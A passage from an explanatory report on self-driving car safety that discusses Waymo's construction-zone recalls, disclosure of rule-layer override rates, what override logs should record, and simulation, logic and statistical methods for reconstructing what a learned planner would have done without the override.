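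The June recall, over freeway construction zones, is better documented. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, gives this sequence from the company's filing:

1. On 11 April, an incident on a freeway led Waymo to review how its cars handled closures.
2. On 19 April, five similar events occurred in Phoenix.
3. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.
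4. On 8 June, Waymo's safety board approved a recall of 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo restricted freeway driving in the affected situations while it worked on new software. The filing, as Jacobs quotes it, blames the behaviour on giving too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The "and/or" leaves room for several quite different failures:

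| What may have happened | What a full log would show |
|---|---|
| The planner and the validation layer both missed the closure | A proposal to enter, no failed check, and no closure in the inputs |
| The planner recognised the closure but gave priority to another hazard, and the layer allowed it | A proposal to enter, no failed check, and a closure in the inputs |
| The planner missed the closure, and the layer detected it but had no rule against entering | A proposal to enter, no failed check, and a closure only in the layer's inputs |
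| The planner proposed to stop or stay out, and the layer rejected this because of another hazard | A safe proposal, a failed check, and a replacement that entered the zone |

In the last case, the override itself would have caused the problem. The public account contains no evidence that this happened, but doesn't rule it out. Waymo's planned remedy doesn't show whether it happened either. Jacobs reports that the remedy would improve how the cars detect construction zones, recognize when they are already in one, and behave once they do. Those changes cover both perception and planning, and could involve the validation layer too.

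Waymo has said that its validation layer checks every trajectory. If the recalled cars had this layer, it didn't keep them out of the construction zones, but a reader can't tell whether it failed to detect the closure, had no suitable rule or chose the wrong replacement trajectory.

The problem later recurred, and The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes recalls over closed freeway lanes and over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Days earlier, the California DMV had barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. The department said three had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy.

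These cars are among the most closely watched in the world, but the public record doesn't show whether they were still proposing the same manoeuvre after June or whether a newer planner had made a new mistake. If it was the same manoeuvre, the summer's work may have dealt with only some closures.

### Should companies disclose override rates?

The best reason to disclose override counts is that they can reveal a dangerous planner long before crash counts do. A regulator with monthly totals sorted by cause could ask about a rise in rejected proposals to run red lights before anybody was hurt. But the counts only reveal dangers that the rule layer recognises. If Waymo's planner and validation layer both missed the cones, the override rate would have stayed flat while cars drove into construction zones.

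Supporters of disclosure can also argue that it is fair, because companies already publish crash comparisons that favour them. A common set of figures would let outsiders check whether a good record comes from a good planner or from a rule layer constantly correcting a bad one. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory incident reporting remains essential to the agency's work. It supports the existing reporting order and isn't specifically about overrides, but the reasoning extends to them.

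Companies would object that the data contains trade secrets, and for raw plans this is a serious concern. Thousands of proposed trajectories, together with the scenes that led to them, would help a competitor learn how a planner merges or negotiates a junction. The sensor data would also show passers-by. The objection is much weaker for a published rate, since "twelve collision-related overrides per 1,000 miles" reveals almost nothing about how the software works. NHTSA and the California DMV already accept confidential material, so a regulator could see the plans while the public saw totals.

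Override rates depend on the rule layer as well as the planner, so regulators can't use them to compare designs. Publishing them would also give companies a reason to loosen their thresholds. Override rates could prove as uninformative as disengagement reports, which California collected for years before concluding that they revealed little about safety.

A regulator could avoid much of this by counting unsafe proposals instead of overrides. Companies would store every proposal, or a random sample, including those the rule layer accepted. The regulator would specify one fixed test, for example whether the proposal would bring the car within half a metre of another road user's recorded position in the next two seconds. A company couldn't lower this count by loosening its own rule layer, because the test doesn't use that layer.

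This test would still be imperfect because it would rely on the company's own perception, so it would miss any pedestrian that the car missed. It would also use the recorded positions of other road users, who might have moved differently if the car had followed the proposed trajectory instead of the one it took. A company could also move its checks inside the planner, so that bad candidates never became proposals. Even so, a count of this kind would be much harder to manipulate than an override rate and would make a better basis for a reporting rule.

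### What a useful log would hold

Whatever companies publish, somebody must first record the right data. For each override, a minimal log would hold:

- **The proposal:** the learned planner's complete trajectory, before any correction.
- **The failed check:** which rule rejected the proposal, the value it measured and the limit in force. "Gap 22 m, minimum 43.2 m" is far more informative than "unsafe distance".
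- **The replacement:** the executed trajectory and the component that produced it.
- **The inputs:** the objects, predictions, traffic lights, map and route that the planner and the rule layer each used, with a short stretch of raw sensor data.
- **The versions:** the exact planner, rule layer, perception software and map, including the thresholds, which engineers can change without touching the code.
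- **The time:** a shared clock or cycle number, so that an analyst can match each proposal to the scene that produced it.

The log also needs to include the proposed trajectories that passed the rule layer's checks. Without them, it has no evidence of the unsafe trajectories that the rule layer missed, so an analyst can't calculate what share the layer caught. Under the first three explanations for Waymo's construction-zone incidents, no check rejected the planner's trajectory, so a log of overrides alone would omit those incidents.

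A modern car could easily store the trajectories. A ten-second trajectory in steps of a tenth of a second has 100 points. With seven numbers per point and four bytes per number, it takes 2.8 kilobytes. Storing both the proposed and the executed trajectory ten times a second would take about 200 megabytes an hour. Raw camera and lidar data takes far more space, so it makes sense to keep it only around overrides and collisions and for a random sample of ordinary driving. California's requirement to keep the 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision could serve as a model.

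An outsider would also need assurance that nobody had altered the log. Some commenters proposed independent verification and tamper-proof audit records to NHTSA, which replied that such new design standards were outside the scope of an incident-reporting order. California's collision recorder must at least store its data in a read-only format. Extending that requirement to proposed trajectories would cost little and would give investigators the material to rerun a planner on the same scene.

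## How can logs show what the planner would have done?

The driving record doesn't show what would have happened if the rule layer had let a rejected proposal through. An estimate of this from logs is called a counterfactual reconstruction. The simplest kind examines only the rejected proposal, while the most elaborate simulates the planner, the car and everyone nearby for several seconds. These methods measure different things, and finding that a proposal was unsafe doesn't prove that the car would have crashed.

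### A stopped van

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h), 20 metres from a stopped van, and the learned planner proposes braking at only 1 m/s². The rule layer rejects this and brakes at 6 m/s², so the car stops 8 metres short of the van.

If the car had followed the proposal to the end, it would have hit the van after 1.8 seconds at

√(12² − 2 × 1 × 20) = 10.2 m/s

The proposal was clearly unsafe. But the planner produces a new trajectory several times a second, and a later one might have braked harder. The outcome depends on when that would have happened:

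| When the planner switches from 1 to 6 m/s² of braking | Outcome |
|---|---|
| After 0.5 seconds | Stops 3.1 m short |
| After 0.8 seconds | Stops 0.3 m short |
| After 0.9 seconds | Hits the van at 2.8 m/s |
| After 1 second | Hits the van at 4.4 m/s |
| Never | Hits the van at 10.2 m/s |

The log of the override shows that the planner made a mistake at one moment. To show that the override prevented a crash, an analyst must show that the planner would have continued making the mistake for more than about 0.8 seconds. The mistake still matters if the planner would have corrected it sooner, because on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a planner that corrects itself after half a second hits the van at 4.4 m/s.

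The opposite can also happen, with the car ending up in a dangerous situation even though every proposal looks acceptable. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, further trained an existing planner by rewarding good complete trajectories. Its open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed-loop simulation, the share of test events with an at-fault collision also rose, from 4.4 to 12.2 percent. The test used only 90 four-second events, and the researchers chose half of them because the original planner had failed on them in open loop.

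The researchers traced the problem to the start of each trajectory. The planner replanned every 0.53 seconds, so the car followed only about the first half-second of each trajectory, which tended to be 0.7 m/s faster than the car's current speed. Such an error barely affected the score, which changed by less than 0.001 on average when the researchers made the first part of recorded human trajectories 1 m/s faster. But the car repeated the error at every replan, so its speed gradually increased.

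### From reading the log to simulating traffic

The available methods form a ladder, on which each step needs more data or more assumptions than the one before:

| Method | What it needs | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the logged proposal | The proposal and the scene | Would the proposal have been unsafe if followed to the end? |
| Open-loop replay | The recorded inputs and the same software version | Does the planner make this proposal again, and which inputs lead to it? |
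| Closed-loop simulation with others replayed | Also a model of the car's motion, and inputs for places the car never reached | Would the planner have corrected itself in time if nobody else had acted differently? |
| Closed-loop simulation with others reacting | Also models of how people respond | What would probably have happened? |

Reading the planner's logged proposal is quick enough to do for every override. Open-loop replay is useful if the log doesn't contain the proposal, or if an engineer wants to know what caused it. For example, the engineer can move a van two metres in the recorded inputs and see whether the proposal changes.

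Open-loop replay is most reliable at the moment of the override, when the recorded inputs are still the ones the planner received. Later inputs come from a car that the rule layer was slowing down. Half a second into the van example, the recorded car is travelling at 9 m/s and could stop in time by braking at 2.7 m/s². Without the override, it would be travelling at 11.5 m/s and would need to brake at 4.7 m/s². If the replayed planner proposes braking at 3 m/s², it appears to have corrected its error, but braking at that rate from 11.5 m/s would not have prevented the crash.

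The planner may also copy the override. When Zhu and colleagues first trained their planner on human driving, it learned to slow down when the car's current acceleration indicated that the driver had started to brake, instead of responding to the scene. In a replay after an override, such a planner could appear to brake for the van when it was only continuing the rule layer's braking. The researchers reduced this dependence on acceleration by setting that input to zero in half of the training examples and adding noise to it in the rest.

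Closed-loop simulation avoids both problems because the simulated car follows the planner's own trajectories from the moment of the override. *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements*, by the simulation-tool vendor Applied Intuition, describes a typical setup. The perception software processes the recorded sensor data in open loop, and the planner then runs in closed loop on the detected objects. The tool has to correct the objects' positions relative to the simulated car because that car is no longer where the real one was.

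An end-to-end planner needs camera images instead of a list of objects, and the real car took no pictures from places it never reached. There are several ways around this:

- **Keep the recorded images.** Zhu and colleagues updated only the simulated car's own speed and position.
- **Prepare new views in advance.** *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates synthetic images from the recorded ones before the test begins, so the test itself needs no interactive simulator.
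- **Generate images during the simulation.** A generative model produces each new view as the simulated car moves.

Keeping the recorded images is much faster than generating video with a model. On the same graphics processor, one simulated run took 0.9 seconds with recorded images and 17 seconds with generated video. Training on recorded images also worked at least as well. The resulting planner completed 95.2 percent of the test events successfully, compared with 93.0 percent for one trained on generated video.

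That result doesn't transfer easily to overrides, because it relies on the simulated car staying close to the recorded one for a few seconds, and hard braking separates them quickly. In the van example, the simulated car reaches the van after 1.8 seconds, but the recorded images still show the van 8 metres ahead. Generated images can also mislead. *RECAST* (2026) tested one planner with different methods of drawing the other vehicles and got different outcomes, so an apparent planning failure may come from a badly drawn car.

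Replaying other road users exactly as recorded is reasonable for a stopped van, and often for a vehicle ahead, whose driver may not respond to what happens behind. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) used this approach for rear-end crashes. Baidu's Apollo software drove the rear car in simulation, while the front car followed a preset path based on real crashes in China. Replay works much less well for a driver behind the car or one trying to merge. Suo (2023) wrote in *MixSim* that the self-driving industry still relied largely on replay in which nobody reacts, and proposed making recorded road users respond to the simulated car.

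### Waymo's 2020 study

The best public precedent for this work involves takeovers by human operators. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes two ways to estimate how the software would drive without supervision. Waymo can run a software version on old logs, which is fast, or drive on public roads with an operator and simulate only the moments after a takeover. Waymo considers the second method highly credible because the software being tested controls the car almost all the time.

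Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied the second method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators. They also included 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. For each disengagement, they worked as follows:

1. They gave the software the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated how the car would have moved. They used the software version that had been running at the time.
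2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movement with the output of a model of how people avoid collisions.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

The third step is necessary because the recorded traffic was responding to what the operator did. Suppose the software slows the car for a pedestrian. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. In the simulation, the software keeps slowing the car, and the recorded car behind hits it. In reality, the driver behind would probably have braked too. Waymo's models give each person a response time and limits on braking and swerving, based on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions. For simplicity, they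 produce a single response to each situation instead of a range.

The study found 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the simulated contacts had also happened on the road, but the simulation showed that they would have been worse if the operator hadn't taken over. More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no contact in simulation.

That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because Waymo counted every disengagement and only a tiny fraction were related to safety. If 29 contacts are less than 0.1 percent of the total, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. The paper doesn't give the share of safety-related takeovers that prevented a contact, but it must have been much higher than 0.1 percent.

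The simulated contacts were also very different from the actual ones:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, as when cars cross or turn at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

The simulations revealed the more serious part of the risk, which the operators had been masking. From the actual contacts alone, the main problem appeared to be other drivers rear-ending Waymo's cars. The simulations added 14 angled collisions, which are more dangerous. On comparable US roads, angled collisions account for 24 percent of fatal crashes and rear-end collisions for 5 percent. Of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle, five occurred only in simulation.

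Schwall and colleagues attribute nearly all the contacts at least partly to mistakes by other people. In four of the simulated contacts, a Waymo car was slowing to turn right with its signal on when another driver tried to pass on the right. The operator took over each time, but in the simulation the Waymo car turned and the two vehicles collided. Developers would want to know that their software kept getting into this situation, even if the other drivers were at fault.

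Some results depended on the researchers' judgement. In one case, a driver was approaching the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, but the simulation still ended in a head-on collision at 29 mph because the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. An alert driver might have swerved. The response models are also limited because they run only after a first check finds an overlap with recorded traffic, so they can remove a contact but can't add one that the check missed.

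Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened and that the simulations may have missed others. Researchers can't check this directly against logs because each episode of real driving has only one recorded outcome, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out.

### From human takeovers to software overrides

Most of Waymo's procedure would also work for overrides. Analysts can restore the software as it was, start from the moment of intervention, check for overlaps and model people's responses. A good override log has the advantage of recording which check failed, whereas an operator's reason for taking over may be unclear.

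The most important difference is which parts of the software analysts simulate. After a takeover, they run the complete driving software, including any checks it contains, so Waymo's results estimate how the whole system would have driven without a human. To estimate what the planner alone would have done, they have to switch off the rule layer, although the company would never put the car on the road in that state.

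They must also decide how long to leave the rule layer off. If they let a single proposal through in the van example and then switch the layer back on, the car loses a tenth of a second and stops about 7 metres short of the van instead of 8. By that test, almost every override would look unnecessary. If they leave the layer off until the danger has passed or the car has crashed, they learn whether the planner would have avoided a crash by itself, which is what matters for masking.

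Overrides can also be far more frequent than takeovers. SafetyNet's rule layer, for example, was in control for 7.9 percent of its road test. Analysts would need to treat consecutive overrides as one event, and perhaps simulate only a sample. Grouping overrides this way is harder for filters that make many small corrections, because the event may have no clear start.

Waymo's 99.9 percent figure doesn't apply to rule-based overrides, because it includes routine disengagements and operators often take over out of caution. A Simplex monitor overrides the planner only when recovery is about to become impossible, so a much larger share of its overrides should end in a simulated crash. The share would be much smaller for a rule layer set to protect passengers' comfort.

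### Making the software repeat itself

Before simulating what the planner would have done, analysts should replay the recording up to the override and check that the result matches the logged proposal. If the log shows braking at 1 m/s² and the replay produces 3 m/s², they can't trust the simulation that follows.

One is the planner's **internal memory**. Many planners and perception systems use information from earlier moments, such as a pedestrian who has just disappeared behind the van. If the replay starts at the override with an empty memory, the pedestrian is missing. Analysts therefore need either a saved copy of the memory or a replay that starts several seconds earlier.

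The memory must also receive new data at the right rate. Zhu and colleagues took a detector trained on data with two updates a second and tested it in cars that recorded ten a second. Its memory then covered too short a period, and parked vehicles appeared to be moving. When the researchers restored the original interval, the detector's accuracy score on a five-camera car rose from 0.207 to 0.420. A replay that skips frames or runs at the wrong rate could introduce the same kind of error.

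Timing can change the result even if the data are identical. Many research vehicles and some commercial ones use ROS 2, a software framework in which components run separately and exchange messages. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) explains that the order in which components run depends on when timers expire and messages arrive, so it can vary between runs. *Xronos* (2022) confirmed in tests of Autoware.Auto, an earlier version of the open-source platform, that the behaviour planner could receive messages from different sources in different orders. The order varied more under heavy load.

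In the van example, a planner that brakes after 0.8 seconds stops in time, and one that brakes after 0.9 seconds doesn't. If a message arrives one planning cycle late in the replay, the analyst could report a crash that wouldn't have happened. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (2026) makes ROS 2 simulations repeatable by fixing when each component reads its inputs and writes its outputs, however long the computation takes. But if the car itself didn't run that way, the log must also record when each component received its messages.

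Some planners also use randomness, for example by starting from random noise and refining it into a trajectory. The same inputs can then produce different trajectories unless the software reuses the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random values. The log should include this seed. If it doesn't, analysts can run the simulation many times and report how often the car crashes. Reporting that the car hit the van in 30 of 100 simulated runs is less misleading than reporting a single crash.

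Runs with and without the override should also use the same random seed, so that chance doesn't explain any difference between them. The simulated dataset *BranchDrive* (2026), for example, keeps the route, scenario, seed and starting moment the same and varies only the car's action.

The **software version** is the easiest thing to get wrong, because companies update their cars constantly. Schwall and colleagues deliberately used the version that was running at the time of each takeover. Waymo had already used those takeovers to improve its newer software, so testing the new version on them would have made it look better than it was. Likewise, running the latest software on the log of an old override can show whether a problem has been fixed, but not whether the override prevented a crash.

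### Log-based simulation in 2026

Developers now routinely replay logs. According to its safety case summary in CleanTechnica, Zoox runs recordings from its fleet through its latest software and uses machine learning to select rare and safety-critical events. This suits Zoox's purpose of deciding whether new software is ready for the road. The summary doesn't report results for the separate collision checker's interventions or whether Zoox reruns old events with the checker switched off.

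*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator that generates the scene as the simulated car moves. Engineers can specify the car's driving actions and ask, for example, whether it could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. Someone investigating a possible false override would ask much the same question. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, therefore has the technique, but the demonstration isn't evidence that the company uses it to study overrides.

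Smaller developers can buy similar tools. Applied Intuition's *Log Management Handbook* recommends closed-loop simulation to find out what would have happened without an intervention. It also warns that the simulation can become inaccurate if the simulated car's behaviour differs too much from the recording. That is a serious limitation for overrides, since the most important ones are those where the planner would have done something very different from what the rule layer did.

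### Could a different plan have avoided the crash?

If a simulation without the override ends in a crash, the planner isn't necessarily to blame. Another driver may have made the crash unavoidable. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, developed a test to separate the two cases. After each simulated collision, they rewound the simulation by two seconds, roughly a human driver's reaction time, and tried again in two ways:

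1. They searched for other settings of the same planner that would have avoided the collision, making up to 100 attempts.
2. If none worked, they replaced the planner with a policy trained to avoid collisions. At each step, it considered 30 random actions and took the one with the lowest estimated risk.

The other vehicles weren't on a fixed recording, so they could respond to the new behaviour. The researchers tried this on a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model at two kinds of junction, with 15,000 runs at each. The other vehicles used 50 learned driving styles, chosen to be as different from one another as possible:

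| Scene | Collisions | Avoidable with other settings | Avoidable only with the other policy | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across the planner's path | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

About three quarters of the collisions were avoidable, and nearly half could have been avoided just by changing settings. This is more useful to a developer than a crash count because it also suggests a fix. In one case, the car braked for a vehicle ahead but then accelerated into it because the planner monitored too narrow an area. Monitoring a wider area would have prevented the collision, though it might have made the car too cautious elsewhere.

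The percentages are weak evidence about real traffic because the simulated cars never exceeded 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h. A collision counted as "unavoidable" if the search found no way to avoid it, so more attempts or a better alternative policy might have prevented some of those collisions.

The result depends heavily on how far back the simulation starts. In the van example, if the planner waits one second before braking hard, the car hits the van after about 2.1 seconds. The collision counts as avoidable if the simulation starts two seconds before impact, when the car still has plenty of room to stop, but as unavoidable if it starts one second before impact, when the car is already braking as hard as it can. For an override, the natural starting point is the moment the rule layer stepped in.

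*XMind* (2026) describes a driving system, based on a language model, that uses such comparisons in later decisions. The system stores the evaluated outcomes of several possible actions so that it can consult them when it next faces a similar risk.

### Putting questions to the code

A simulation tests one situation at a time. If the planner would have hit a van 20 metres away, it may or may not have hit one at 21 metres. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, use mathematical logic to cover a whole range of situations at once. Their tool, soid, lets an investigator ask three kinds of question about a logged decision:

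- **Did** the car do this?
- **Might** it have done this in at least one of a set of similar situations?
- **Would** it have done this in all of them?

The tool first turns the log into a list of equations, such as "the other car's turn signal = right". The investigator then loosens one or more of them, for example by allowing any signal. Symbolic execution works through the decision code with these values left open and records the conditions that lead to each path. Finally, a program called a solver either finds values that produce the behaviour in question or proves that none exist.

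Judson and colleagues tested this on a simulated crash. A self-driving car without the right of way entered a junction because an approaching car was signalling a right turn, but the other car went straight on and they collided. The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car with different rewards, all of which entered the junction in that situation. They then asked whether each might have stayed where it was:

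| Training reward | If the other car's signal had been different | If its position could also have been different |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, with a heavy penalty for crashing | Yes | Yes |
| Speed only | No | No |
| Mainly for causing crashes | No | Yes |

These answers distinguish three cars that behaved identically in the crash. The car trained for speed alone would have driven into the junction in every case the questions covered, while the one trained to cause crashes would sometimes have waited. A question about what the car actually did took about 4 seconds to answer, and one that changed the signal took about 8. Questions that allowed a range of positions took between two and five minutes, most of it spent on symbolic execution, which had to follow 19 paths through the code instead of three.

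The method has no model of traffic, so it can establish what the car would have decided but not whether a crash would have followed. It requires a log and code that match what ran in the car, and it can't yet handle programs that use randomness. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Each car in the experiment used a small decision model, and a network that plans from camera images is vastly larger. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a solver could analyze such a network in a reasonable time.

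A rule layer is a much better candidate, because its code is often short and its limits are explicit. Judson and colleagues give a few lines of code for RSS's braking response as an example of what their tool is designed to examine, although their simulated cars didn't use that code. After an override, an investigator could ask whether the rule layer would have accepted braking at 1 m/s² at any distance between 15 and 25 metres. If the solver finds such a distance, the investigator can try that specific case in simulation.

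## How far can a reconstruction be trusted?

The answer depends partly on what "without the override" means. Take the planner that keeps proposing to close a 40-metre gap to 10 metres while the rule layer holds the car back. An analyst could remove any of three things:

| What the analyst removes | What follows in this example | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| One override | The car speeds up for a tenth of a second, then the layer restores the gap | The effect of a single planning cycle, usually close to nothing |
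| Every override until the danger has passed | The gap shrinks to 10 metres over several seconds, and the car may crash if the vehicle ahead brakes hard | Whether the layer prevented a crash on this occasion |
| The rule layer, permanently | The car follows at 10 metres on every trip | How often the planner would crash by itself |

Adding up the results for individual overrides doesn't give the crash rate of a car with no rule layer. Such a car would have reached each junction at a slightly different time and met different traffic, so many of the logged situations would not have happened and others would have taken their place. To estimate that rate, developers have to simulate whole drives from the start. A log is more useful for judging a single dangerous event with all later overrides switched off.

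### Infer, change, run forward

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* applies a recipe from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For an override, the steps are:

1. Infer the hidden circumstances from the whole log, including the part after the override.
2. Change the decision, so that the car follows the planner instead of the rule layer.
3. Run the situation forward under the same circumstances.

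Analysts can easily forget to use later recordings to infer what was present at the moment of the override. Suppose the planner proposes to turn right past a parked bus, the rule layer stops the car, and a second later a cyclist rides out from behind the bus. No sensor could detect the cyclist at the moment of the override. A simulation that starts only from the data up to that moment will rarely include a cyclist, so it estimates what usually happens when a car makes that turn. The analyst wants to know what would have happened this time, with the cyclist that the later recording shows was there.

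Let H be the recording up to the override, F the recording after it, and w the hidden circumstances. An ordinary forecast draws w from p(w | H), the distribution of circumstances given the history. A counterfactual draws w from p(w | H, F), which also uses the recording after the override.

F also contains consequences of the override. A driver waiting in a side street may have pulled out because the car braked. If the analyst copies that movement into a simulation where the car doesn't brake, the two may collide, even though the driver would probably have waited. The reconstruction should include the cyclist but not the driver's decision, and the log doesn't show which events resulted from the override.

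Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, tried to detect such influences automatically. They extracted each driver's decisions to change speed, then simulated alternative decisions to test whether one driver's choice affected another's. On 3,396 scenes from real traffic, this worked significantly better than methods that use only statistical patterns in the recordings. But the scenes were simple, with two cars in convoy and an unrelated third vehicle, and the method assumes that every driver picks a target speed and accelerates or brakes to reach it. Negotiation at a junction is much harder to model this way.

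### Why statistics from the logs aren't enough

A company with a million logged overrides might hope to avoid simulation and let statistics do the work. **Off-policy evaluation** is the standard tool. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, define it as estimating the value of one policy from data that a different policy collected. The usual method gives more weight to logged actions that the new policy would take more often:

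V = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged events. For event i, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action the car took, and rᵢ is the outcome, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. μ is the probability that the car took that action with the rule layer on, and π is the probability that the planner alone would have taken it.

Suppose a log has 1,000 events and the road ahead is either clear or blocked. The planner always proposes to go. The rule layer allows this when the road is clear and always brakes when it is blocked:

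| Road | Events | Action taken | Crashes | Weight π/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | Go | 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Blocked | 100 | Brake | 0 | 0/1 = 0 |

The formula gives a crash rate of zero. The planner's true rate could be anything from zero to 10 percent, depending on how many of the 100 blocked roads would have led to a crash. The log may well contain the planner's proposal to go, but not the result, because the car never went. Every blocked road gets a weight of zero, so more data of the same kind won't help.

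Researchers in other fields know this problem well. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) explains that reweighting can't evaluate an action that had no chance of appearing in the log, and treats a policy with no randomness as the extreme case. A fixed rule layer comes close to that extreme for the proposals it overrides, which are the ones that matter most here.

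Randomizing the overrides would solve the problem in principle. If the layer let the planner proceed on a random tenth of the blocked roads, each of those ten events would get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Three crashes among them would give an estimated rate of 3 × 10 / 1,000, or 3 percent. But with only ten trials, the 95 percent confidence interval would still run from about 0.7 to 6.5 percent, and nobody could justify allowing three crashes on a public road to get this estimate.

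The example also treats each event as a single decision, but a two-second event contains 20 planning cycles, so its weight is the product of 20 ratios. If the layer were disabled at random in half of all cycles, only about one event in a million would run from start to finish without an override.

### Evidence from near the threshold and from test tracks

Logs hold some evidence about proposals close to the layer's limit. If the minimum gap is 24 metres, the car carries out a proposal to follow at 24.1 metres but not one to follow at 23.9, and the two situations are otherwise much alike. When the logged policy has no randomness, *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) bases its estimates on such cases. For a rule layer, these cases would show whether the mildest overrides were necessary, but not what would happen if the car carried out a proposal to drive into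 a parked van, which is far beyond the limit.

The same paper describes an older approach that treats a policy that changed over time as one mixed policy. Rule layers also change over time. If an update lowers the minimum gap from 43 metres to 24, the log contains some proposals to follow at 30 metres that the old version stopped and others that the new version allowed. Comparing them requires no extra testing, but the same update may also have changed the planner. The log would also lack outcomes for the worst proposals, because no sensible version of the layer would allow them.

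To assess more extreme proposals, analysts have to make an assumption about how risk changes with distance from the limit. Khan and colleagues assume that it changes no faster than a set rate, and calculate upper and lower bounds from that. For example, suppose that following at 24 metres leads to a near-collision in 0.1 percent of cases, and that the risk changes by at most two percentage points per metre. The risk at 22 metres is then between 0 and 4.1 percent, which is informative, but at 10 metres it is between 0 and 28.1 percent, which is too wide a range to be informative. The maximum rate is itself a guess, and analysts can't confirm it from the logs for gaps the car never had.

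*DOLCE* (2025) mentions another option, which is to ask a different question that can be answered from the data. A developer could estimate the effect of lowering the minimum gap by one metre instead of the effect of removing the minimum. That is a sensible way to tune a threshold, but the developer would learn little about masking from it.

On a closed track, unlike on public roads, engineers can switch off the rule layer, put a foam car in the lane and see whether the planner brakes. The test vehicle, its brakes and its sensors are real, but the other traffic follows a script, the team can run only a few repetitions, and the planner may respond differently to a foam car than to a real one.

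Track tests can also expose faults in a simulator. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to find the least risky places to try manoeuvres such as a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face its direction of travel, and then measured a real vehicle there. The simulator produced 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of the real body roll. The real vehicle peaked at 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in simulation. On the same curve, that difference alone would multiply sideways acceleration by about five, so the acceleration figures may overstate the simulator's error. The roll error is harder to explain by speed, because the slower vehicle rolled far more. A simulator like this might be adequate for gentle braking but wrong about an emergency swerve.

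### What the cameras would have seen

Most reconstructions therefore rely on simulation, and its errors grow with the time since the override. If the rule layer braked 3 m/s² harder than the planner proposed, the simulated car is 1.5 metres ahead of the recorded one after one second, 6 metres after two and 13.5 metres after three. The simulator has to fill in the missing camera views from these positions.

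*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) compared reconstructed views from positions to one side of the recorded camera with real photographs. The errors grew with distance from the camera's original position, and a detector missed traffic signs in the reconstructed views that were visible in the photographs. If a planner runs a stop sign in such a simulation, the reason may be that the reconstructed sign was illegible.

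The camera does not record every side of other vehicles. *RECAST* generates a complete vehicle from a single recorded view, using a model adapted to images of about 20,000 real vehicles. The result is plausible, but its far side may not match the real vehicle's.

A **driving world model** is a neural network that takes recent camera images and a path for the car, and generates video of the whole scene as it might unfold. Developers often present these models as able to show what would have happened if the car had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* tested this claim.

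The researchers used the CARLA simulator, where they could run the same world more than once. They built 186 cases in which a vehicle emerged from a side street, cut in ahead or braked ahead, and ran each case three times:

- The car followed its original path and the event occurred. This was the "log".
- The car sped up, slowed down or stopped, and the event still occurred. This was the correct counterfactual.
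- The car made the same change, but the event didn't occur. This was a reference for a prediction that missed it.

The models had to predict one second of video. A score of 0 meant the prediction was like the version without the event, and 1 meant it matched the correct counterfactual. Two models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored only 0.24 to 0.38 overall when given the history and the new path, their usual inputs. The videos often looked convincing, but the emerging car was missing from the side-street examples shown.

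The researchers then added evidence recorded after the change of action, as the causal recipe requires. They estimated the distance to each point in the recorded images, calculated how those points would look from the car's new position, and had the world model fill in the rest. The scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70 without retraining. An override log always contains this later recording, so a reconstruction should normally use it.

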